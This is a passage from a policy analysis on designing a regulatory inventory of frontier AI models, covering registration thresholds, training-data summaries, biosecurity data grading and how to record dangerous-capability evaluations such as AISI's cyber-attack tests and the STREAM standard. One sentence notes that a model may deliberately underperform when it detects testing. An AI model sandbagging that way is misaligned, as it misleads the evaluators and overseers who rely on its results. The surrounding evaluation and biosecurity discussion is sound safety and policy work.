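New York requires a frontier developer to register only if it passes the $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and because the law counts affiliates, a large company cannot avoid registering by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP without having to register. The test also uses revenue from the previous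 calendar year, so a company that grew from $400 million to $4 billion in a year would not have to register until the next one. Revenue is therefore a poor test of who should register, though it is a sensible basis for deciding how much a company must report.

A capability trigger comes closer to the purpose of an inventory. The EU formally uses one. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. One study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* quantifies capability by combining scores from many existing benchmarks into a few measures of overall ability.

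Overall ability is an imperfect guide for the official with the pathogen case, because a model could be mediocre at mathematics and programming but excellent at virology. The Commission also expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might no longer be anywhere near the most advanced. Developers can test capabilities only after at least some of the training, and a developer that runs no tests may never discover that it should have registered.

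In an example from McKernon and colleagues, a developer would register a model that met any one of four conditions: 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 training tokens, 10^12 active parameters, or their lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for sensitive fields. The lower threshold covers models trained mainly on data from such a field and models shown to make its dangers easier to bring about. The fields include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy and improve itself. The table applies the main triggers to four models, two of them hypothetical.

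| Model | EU threshold, 10^25 FLOP | New York threshold, 10^26 FLOP | Example from McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, by Epoch's estimate) | Above | Above | Register |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Above | Below | Register only if shown to be dangerous in a sensitive field |
| The distilled model described above (2.6 × 10^24) | Below; the Commission could designate it | Below | Register only if shown to be dangerous in a sensitive field |
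| A protein-design model (2 × 10^23) | Below, and probably not general-purpose | Below | Register |

The combined approach is clearly better than any single trigger. Its weakness is that a distilled model gets an entry only if somebody tests it. Requiring developers to register any model they distill from one already in the inventory could reduce the risk of missing these models.

### What counts as one model

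The EU has the broadest definition of a model. The Commission counts a large pre-training run and everything the same developer later does to the resulting model as one model. Epoch counts models in much the same way in its projections. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and Epoch counts the two as one. This keeps the record short, but a single entry would still need separate test results for V3 and R1, because R1 was much better at problems that need long chains of reasoning.

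In New York, a large developer must produce a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own safety framework sets the criteria for which changes count, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Two developers could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it.

McKernon and colleagues would let developers group their models into families. The family's entry would describe its most capable member on each of several measures, including size, training compute, amount of data and specific dangerous abilities. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the previous best by some margin, such as 20%, or came out more than two years after the family's first registration. Otherwise the developer would report only the new version's name. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets a company register a drug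 once for several strengths.

The 20% rule needs a fixed starting point. If developers compare each version with the one before, they could double the training compute through four successive increases of 19% without making a new full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this. The rule is weaker for dangerous abilities, because the proposal does not require developers to run the tests that would reveal a 20% improvement.

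Safeguards also make models harder to count. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. An inventory would count two models if it listed products but one if it listed pre-training runs. A sensible inventory would have one entry for the weights, stating what the model can do without safeguards, and a line beneath it for each version on sale. The Commission similarly does not let a developer avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards.

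### When someone else modifies a model

The Commission considers a company that modifies another developer's model to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

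For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for some 5.2 trillion tokens of further training. A group that wanted to make the model better at virology would need far less. Training it on a billion tokens of research papers would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/5,200 of that threshold. The test is therefore almost useless for keeping a record of dangerous capabilities. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet it today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

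If a company modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, and the original has systemic risk, the threshold falls back to a third of 10^25 FLOP. Oddly, this is ten times stricter than the ordinary rule for an original that took 10^26 FLOP. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create paperwork for its customers. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the data it added, so its entry would be of little use without a link to the original model's entry.

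In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing how the original and modified models behave. They wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, though it does not represent the Commission's position. One of their methods scores both models in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences. If the original scored 4, 3, 5 and 4, and the modified version 4, 3.5, 5 and 4.5, the distance would be 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. A regulator would treat the modified version as a new model if the distance exceeded some limit.

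The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two unrelated models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, we would expect both to be right on 64% of the questions and to choose the same wrong answer on a little over 1%, so they would agree on about 65%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

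Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad profiles because breadth is what makes a model general-purpose. They acknowledge that these profiles would not pick out a model that had improved at only a few specific tasks. An inventory of dangerous capabilities needs to catch such models, and a version retrained for virology might be one. Comparing answers to a set of virology questions would be more likely to expose the change, but would not show whether the model had got better or worse. A low similarity score should therefore lead to a proper test.

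Neither method sets a limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a policy choice, and testing every modified model would take a lot of work. They propose experiments to test whether easier measures, such as the amount of data or compute used in a modification, can predict the change in behaviour. Until someone runs them, an inventory could require a short entry for any modification aimed at a sensitive field, however much compute it used.

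### Who holds a model

The laws mostly put duties on the company that developed or sells a model, not on everyone who has a copy of the weights. In the EU, a company that commissions a model from another firm and markets it under its own name is the provider, even if the firm that built it keeps a copy. If a developer uploads its model to an online repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only use, license or host other people's models, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Of the government reporting requirements so far, only those in the revoked US order directly covered who possessed the weights.

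This leaves out many copies. A closed model may run in data centres that belong to several cloud companies, each of which has the weights on its machines but no right to use them for itself. The cloud companies' customers can use the model without having a copy, and some can fine-tune it through an online interface while the weights stay with the developer. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may then help to determine whether the customer or the developer has modified the model.

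An entry should therefore name the developer, the other organisations that have copies of the weights, and the main services that offer the model. The official with the pathogen case would call the developer about test results, but she might need the hosting companies to switch a service off.

A list of who holds an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can never be complete. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes a powerful server, but anyone can keep a copy or pass it on without telling Meta. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer that uploaded a model remains its provider however many copies exist. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider instead.

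The EU also excuses developers of free, open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, unless the model has systemic risk. These developers must still publish a summary of the training data. Regulators may therefore have the least information about small models that anyone can download, which could include biological models.

An open-weight model needs only one entry, under its developer, because trying to register every download would be pointless. The entry should give the date the weights became public and name any companies that run the model as a large service. Hadfield's proposed power to suspend a registration could stop those companies from offering the model, but would not affect copies on private machines. The entry should stay in the inventory even if the developer withdraws the files or goes out of business, because people will still have their downloaded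 copies.

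## Describing training data

A developer can describe its training data with a single number or with a long file on every source. The usual form for the longer description comes from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper that Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet giving its operating limits and recommended uses. The paper lists questions for dataset creators about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

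A datasheet describes one dataset, but a frontier model's training corpus combines many, and the developer may have made only some of them. Current laws on training data therefore require a summary of the whole corpus, with much less detail on each part than a datasheet gives.

### What a data entry can record

The fields below run roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the developer records | What a reader can infer | Cost to the developer |
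|---|---|---|
| Size, by type of data | Rough training compute, if the model's size is public; whether the model is mainly a biological one | Almost none |
| Sources | Which subjects the model has probably learned about | Little work, but it helps competitors and people who may sue |
| Means of collection | Whether the data came from the open web, a purchase, users or another AI model | Little, if the developer kept its records |
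| Period covered | Whether a particular discovery or leak could be in the corpus | Little for new data; sometimes impossible for old collections |
| Filtering | Which knowledge the developer tried to keep out | Little to describe; more to carry out |
| Hazardous material | Which dangerous knowledge the model had a chance to learn | A scan of the whole corpus, plus expert judgement on what to look for |

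Scanning training data for hazardous content is inexpensive, and much easier than agreeing on what counts as hazardous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered a corpus of roughly 550 billion tokens for hazardous biology in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $8,600 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. At the same rate, scanning the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $245,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

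An entry for a large language model needs to give the amount and kind of hazardous material in its training data. A yes-or-no box would be almost useless, because nearly every developer would have to tick yes. O'Brien and colleagues found that 8.42% of the documents in their initial collection of ordinary web text contained two or more terms from their list of warning words. Many of those documents were probably harmless. In a smaller collection used late in training, the word list caught 9.36% of documents, and a closer check with a classifier cut that to 4.96%.

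### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training content by the time it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form with three sections.

The first section identifies the provider, the exact version of the model, the date it went on the market and any model it was adapted from. The company then ticks the types of data it used and a size range for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have three ranges of their own. The company also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

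The middle range for text is too wide to be much use for checking compute. By the usual formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on a corpus in that range could have taken anywhere from 2.4 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, from far below the EU's threshold to more than twice it. McKernon and colleagues wanted token counts to within 5%. The form lets a company give an approximate size, but a company with something to hide will tick the range instead.

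The second section is about sources, and the detail varies with the kind of source:

- **Public datasets.** The company names and links to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type that it used. It describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data.** The company states whether it bought any from rightsholders, and of what type. It does not name the sellers.
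- **Other private data.** The company names these datasets only if their use is already public knowledge, and otherwise describes them.
- **Scraped data.** The company names its web crawlers, explains how they behaved, gives the dates of collection, describes the sites and lists the largest domains.
- **User data.** The company states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services.
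- **Synthetic data.** The company names any model on the market whose output it trained on, and describes any unreleased ones.
- **Anything else**, such as scanned books or examples written by paid staff.

The 3% rule lets a company leave many datasets unnamed. At most 33 datasets of one type can each exceed 3% of the total, and a company that used 40 public text collections of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2.5%. If a company trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would need more than 300 billion tokens to qualify as large. The collection of hazardous biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own models had about 150 million tokens, roughly 1/2,000 of that threshold. The company could describe such a collection as "scientific text" and still comply.

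For scraped data, the company lists the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. A company that scraped 20 million domains would list 2 million. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a small firm with the same crawl would list 1,000. A small firm that scraped 400 domains would list 20.

This rule works better for a newspaper checking whether a company took its articles than for identifying hazardous data, because a site with a few hundred pages of laboratory protocols would rarely be among the largest. The list also gives only domain names of the form "example.com", so an entry for nih.gov, the US National Institutes of Health, could mean health advice for patients or the genome sequences of viruses. The European Commission recommends that companies voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain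 missing from the list.

In the third section, the company explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content, such as terrorist material and images of child abuse. The form has no field for lawful but hazardous content, which could include a published virology paper. The Commission designed the summary mainly for people with legal rights in the data. It says that researchers might also use the summary to study the data's risks, but they would have to infer those risks from the names of datasets and websites.

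A developer that trains its model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change the summary materially. The notice doesn't define a material change, so a developer that added 150 million tokens of dangerous biology to a corpus of 10 trillion, increasing its size by 0.0015%, might reasonably think the update could wait six months. For models on sale before August 2025, a developer may leave gaps where it can no longer recover the information, if it explains them.

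### Who has published one

Very few companies had published a summary by early 2026. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five, none of them from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They judged that all but the summary for Microsoft's Phi model passed. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model. They argue that large companies have no excuse if small teams can fill in the form. This is fair about the workload, but open-source developers have usually published their data already and have fewer commercial secrets to lose.

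*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) scores developers' public summaries of their training content using 242 checks on matters such as clarity, completeness and ease of access. A good score shows that the summary is well made. The checks include correctness, but a reader without the training data can do little to test whether a developer left something out. The AI Office can verify that a company has filled in the form properly, but the Commission's notice rules out checking the data work by work.

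The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, and 24 August was a Monday while 29 August was a Saturday. The public probably heard about the requests on the later date, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

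One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance talks. Boursorama, citing the Commission, gives "more than thirty" as the total for both sets, so the number of companies without a summary is uncertain. The figure may also be too low because, by Mondaq's account, a company that had joined the talks but published nothing would not have received the second set.

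Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, that some of the companies were Chinese, and that a request does not establish a violation. The Commission had not published the recipients' names. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names two of them, but in connection with cyberattacks by their models. No fine or formal finding over a missing summary appears to have followed so far.

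### California's version

California's training data law, AB 2013, is separate from SB 53 and has applied since January 2026. A developer of a generative AI system that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The law covers systems of any size released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence uses.

The summary has twelve items. Several match the EU's form, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (which the developer may give as ranges), the collection period and the use of synthetic data. Others go a little further. The developer explains how the datasets serve the system's purpose, how it cleaned or modified them, and when it first used them. It also states whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent.

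AB 2013 has no standard form and no rule for listing websites, so one developer can write a paragraph and another ten pages. It also sets no penalty of its own. Its big advantage for an inventory is that a developer must post a new summary when retraining or fine-tuning materially changes what a system does or how well it does it. In the EU, few companies that adapt someone else's model use enough compute to have to publish a summary. A start-up that retrained an open model on virology papers and offered it to Californians would have to describe those papers under California law but probably not under EU law. It could still describe them as "scientific articles", since California also has no item for hazardous content.

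### Grading hazardous data

To record hazardous material consistently, developers need a shared scale. Biologists have proposed one for their own field. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy paper in *Science*, would control access to a small part of new biological data according to how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out the scheme's five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs:

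- **BDL-0** is the vast majority of biological data, and anyone could use it freely.
- **BDL-1** would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Providers would manage access and keep logs.
- **BDL-2** concerns how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment and escape detection. Users would also have to prove their identity.
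- **BDL-3** concerns what makes viruses that infect people spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment. Users would need approval for each use.
- **BDL-4** covers variants that are more dangerous in these ways than natural strains, from virus families that could cause a human pandemic. Providers would screen users in advance.

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a secure computing environment. They would bring their code to the data and take out only results that someone had checked. If they trained a model there on high-hazard data, they could not take the weights away.

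Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more loosely, as support for data controls to keep AI from being used for weapons, so the endorsement is weaker evidence that the researchers agree on these five levels.

An inventory could use the levels even if no government adopted the controls. A developer would state the highest level in its corpus and how much data it had at that level. If providers kept access logs, an official could compare them with developers' filings. This would be one of the few ways to check a data entry without relying on the developer.

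The scale would need changes before an inventory could use it. All four restricted levels concern viruses, so a literal reading would put data on the bacterium that causes anthrax at BDL-0. The examples are mostly sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, whereas a chatbot is trained mainly on prose. The levels also depend on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise as too vague when it appears in existing research rules. They propose an independent board to turn the levels into objective rules that name particular virus families and amounts of data. The scheme applies only to newly created data, but an inventory would also have to grade the older data that developers already have.

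### Does removing the data remove the ability?

A training data entry is useful evidence about capability only if models not trained on hazardous material are less capable of causing harm. Experiments so far suggest that they are, at least for specialised knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, identical except for their data and safeguards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a four-hundredth of the EU's threshold. The team trained one model on all the data. For the strictest filter, they removed every document with two or more terms from the word list. For a milder one, they passed some of those documents to a classifier and kept the ones it labelled safe.

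They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could beat chance on the original questions without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

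More importantly, the team tested whether further training on the hazardous papers could restore the knowledge to the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner. A developer that could document such filtering would have much better evidence that its open-weight model is safe than one that had only trained its model to refuse.

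Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could easily run the training for longer. They think good data would be harder to get, since the creators of the hazardous papers and test questions spent over $200,000 assembling them. If they are right, it could be as important to record who holds such collections as who holds the models.

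The result is limited because the models were small and weaker than others of their size, and because answering questions about biology is very different from helping someone in a laboratory. A much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also expect filtering to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Filtering would probably not work well for hacking either, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer would remove.

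The capabilities of biological models also depend on their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, left out certain viral data, and that both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the same researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. The missing data therefore mattered, and anyone with the weights and the sequences could add it by fine-tuning. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that define their higher levels. If that becomes common, the levels will need revising.

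### When a data entry can replace a test

For a biological model, the data entry may be the earliest warning of dangerous capabilities. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a US National Academies report that treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities, and notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas. An official who learned that a developer had acquired a large set of BDL-4 data would have reason to ask for tests even before the model existed.

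For a general chatbot, a data entry is a much weaker substitute. Hazardous text in the corpus shows only that the model had a chance to learn from it. A clean corpus is better evidence, if the developer explains what it filtered and how, how much it removed, and how it checked the result. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content but gave no precise details on any of these points.

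Accurate documentation of a clean corpus can still mislead when a developer trains on another model's output. The distilled model in the last section was trained on a trillion tokens generated by a larger model. Its developer could truthfully list no virology papers even if the larger model had learned from such papers and passed that knowledge on. The EU's form partly addresses this by requiring developers to name the larger model and link to its summary. An inventory should also give the smaller model the larger one's hazard level until tests show otherwise. The effects of synthetic text are also hard to predict. O'Brien and colleagues wrote deliberately false documents about hazardous biology to confuse their filtered models, but training on them often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at guessing.

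Once someone else has a model's weights, they can fine-tune a copy to restore knowledge that the developer removed. The inventory is then out of date because it has no entry for the modified copy, even if the developer's entry for the original model is still accurate.

A model can also use information that it was never trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the same kind of hazardous questions. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Most commercial chatbots can search the web, and the EU's form does not require developers to describe what a model looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from it. A novice may need such a chatbot to explain the papers it finds. It adds little for someone who can already understand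 them, since, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, a person could run the search without it. The official with the pathogen case should therefore not rule out a model with web search just because its training data was clean.

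## Recording evidence of a dangerous capability

Nobody could accurately fill in the column that the official with the pathogen case would like, headed "can help make a pathogen", with a yes or a no beside each model. A yes wouldn't show whether the model succeeded once in a hundred attempts or every time, whether its safeguards were on, or whether the task was easy for a biology student or too hard for most virologists. A no might be recorded because of weak elicitation, because the model refused to answer, or because nobody tested it.

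If an inventory records dangerous capabilities in a yes-or-no column, readers could easily mistake a blank for a no when nobody has tested for the capability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares testing at eight developers, notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not for chemical ones. The model's entry for chemical weapons would therefore be blank.

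An inventory should record each test as a separate piece of evidence, together with the conclusion the testers drew from it. One model might have dozens of these entries.

### Building an entry

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about one of its hacking tests to fill in most of an entry. The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, and a follow-up in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

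The first field is the harm that the testers fear, because a score means little to readers who don't know what it is supposed to predict. In this case, the testers fear that an attacker could use a model to take over a company's computer network with little human help. The next field is the task that stands in for that harm. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to capture, from reconnaissance to full control.

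Results depend heavily on the choice of task. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skills one at a time, but completed the 32-step attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right about 96% of the time would finish the attack only about three times in ten.

The entry needs the exact version of the model. AISI tested one checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during development) for the April post and a newer one for the May post. Both were called Claude Mythos Preview, so the product name alone would not show which one was tested. The entry should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. AISI did not specify this in its posts, so readers cannot tell whether the model refused in any of the seven failed attempts in April.

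An inventory entry needs more than a word or two on elicitation. AISI told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget could probably succeed in more than 3 in 10 attempts.

A human baseline helps readers interpret the score. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. An inventory should mark this figure as an estimate, because timing experts gives better evidence. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in a separate suite of shorter hacking exercises.

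The score should include partial success. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but it completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview. If the inventory recorded only completed attacks, Opus 4.6 would look the same as a model that could not get past the first step.

| Field | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Takeover of a company's network with little human help | Same |
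| Task tested | "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack | Same |
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elicitation | Instructions to attack, network access, up to 100 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Human baseline | About 20 hours (estimate) | Same |
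| Score | 3 completed | 6 completed |
| Uncertainty (95% interval) | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Conclusion | Can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access; unknown for well-defended ones | Same |

### How much ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a small number of attempts. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

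interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, this gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often, but the intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap alone does not establish whether the checkpoints differ. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. These results therefore do not show that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. With the same success rates over 30 attempts each, equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

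AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. An inventory should record that result in its own entry, so that readers can see that both results are evidence of an improvement.

The difference between the checkpoints matters less to the risk of attack than it seems, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. At 11%, the bottom of the April interval, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about two-thirds. A real company might notice the first failure and block later attempts, but AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

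That limitation belongs in the conclusion field. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot be sure about well-defended ones. The conclusion should be in plain words like these, because companies' names for their own thresholds mean different things. AISI's May post is a good model of how precise to be. In it, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in its test suite. An inventory that shortened this to "can hack for 16 minutes" would leave out the success rate, the token budget, the comparison with experts and the restriction to similar tasks.

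### The STREAM standard

STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is the most developed template for this kind of entry. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting the fuller one. The table gives one criterion from each of the six categories.

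| Category | Number of criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show this, the reasons for them, and whether the testers set them in advance |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the model answered | If the testers used only part of a test, its full length and how they chose the part |
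| Elicitation | 3 | The prompting methods, tools and sampling strategy | Details such as token limits and, if possible, example prompts |
| Performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of times the testers ran the test |
| Baseline | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer committed to this beforehand, in public or with a credible outsider |

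McCaslin and colleagues also provide a three-page form that an inventory could adopt with few changes. They sensibly let a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them.

STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could score full marks for clearly describing a badly designed one. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, but many readers would make that mistake if an inventory displayed STREAM scores next to models' names.

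The standard is also limited to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It only touches on uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Uplift studies are closer to what the official in the pathogen case needs, but they are hard to do well. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they substitute a harmless one, which may not be equally difficult to make. They may also have only days to run a study, while an attacker could spend months learning from a chatbot. An inventory would need extra fields for who took part, how long they had and what replaced the dangerous material.

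### Ruling a capability in or out

STREAM asks developers to say what each test could prove, because few tests are equally informative whether the model passes or fails. Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, and passing a hard, realistic test is strong evidence that it has it, but the opposite results prove little. McCaslin and colleagues use "rule-out" threshold for a score that gives high confidence that a capability is absent, and "rule-in" threshold for one that gives high confidence that it is present.

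In one example, a developer tests whether a model can solve laboratory problems by giving it multiple-choice questions on which science undergraduates score 60%. Real laboratory work is harder than picking an answer from a list, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model could not give expert help. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that it could, so the developer would need to test further.

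Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than passing is that it has one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that models with the ability pass 98% of the time and models without it pass 70% of the time. Someone who initially gave the ability a 50% chance should lower that to about 6% after a failure and raise it to about 58% after a pass.

Those figures assume that the model tried to answer. If its safeguards made it refuse 30% of the time, whether or not it had the capability, and each refusal counted as a failure, the probability after a failure would be about 38%. An inventory should therefore not accept a "no" from a test with the safeguards on unless the entry also shows how often the model refused. A model may also deliberately underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

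A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the capability being tested. "Cooling Tower" is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the next checkpoint completed the whole attack. An inventory that recorded "no" for the April result would have misstated what the test showed and misled readers about how close the model was to succeeding.

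Developers should set their thresholds before they run a test. A company that planned to rule out a capability if its model scored below 60%, and then saw a score of 62%, would be tempted to raise the threshold to 65%. STREAM allows a developer to change a threshold later if it discloses the change.

### How published reports score

In spring 2025, even the more detailed reports left out much of what STREAM asks for. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and 8 of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the other 7, which included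 giving example questions, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

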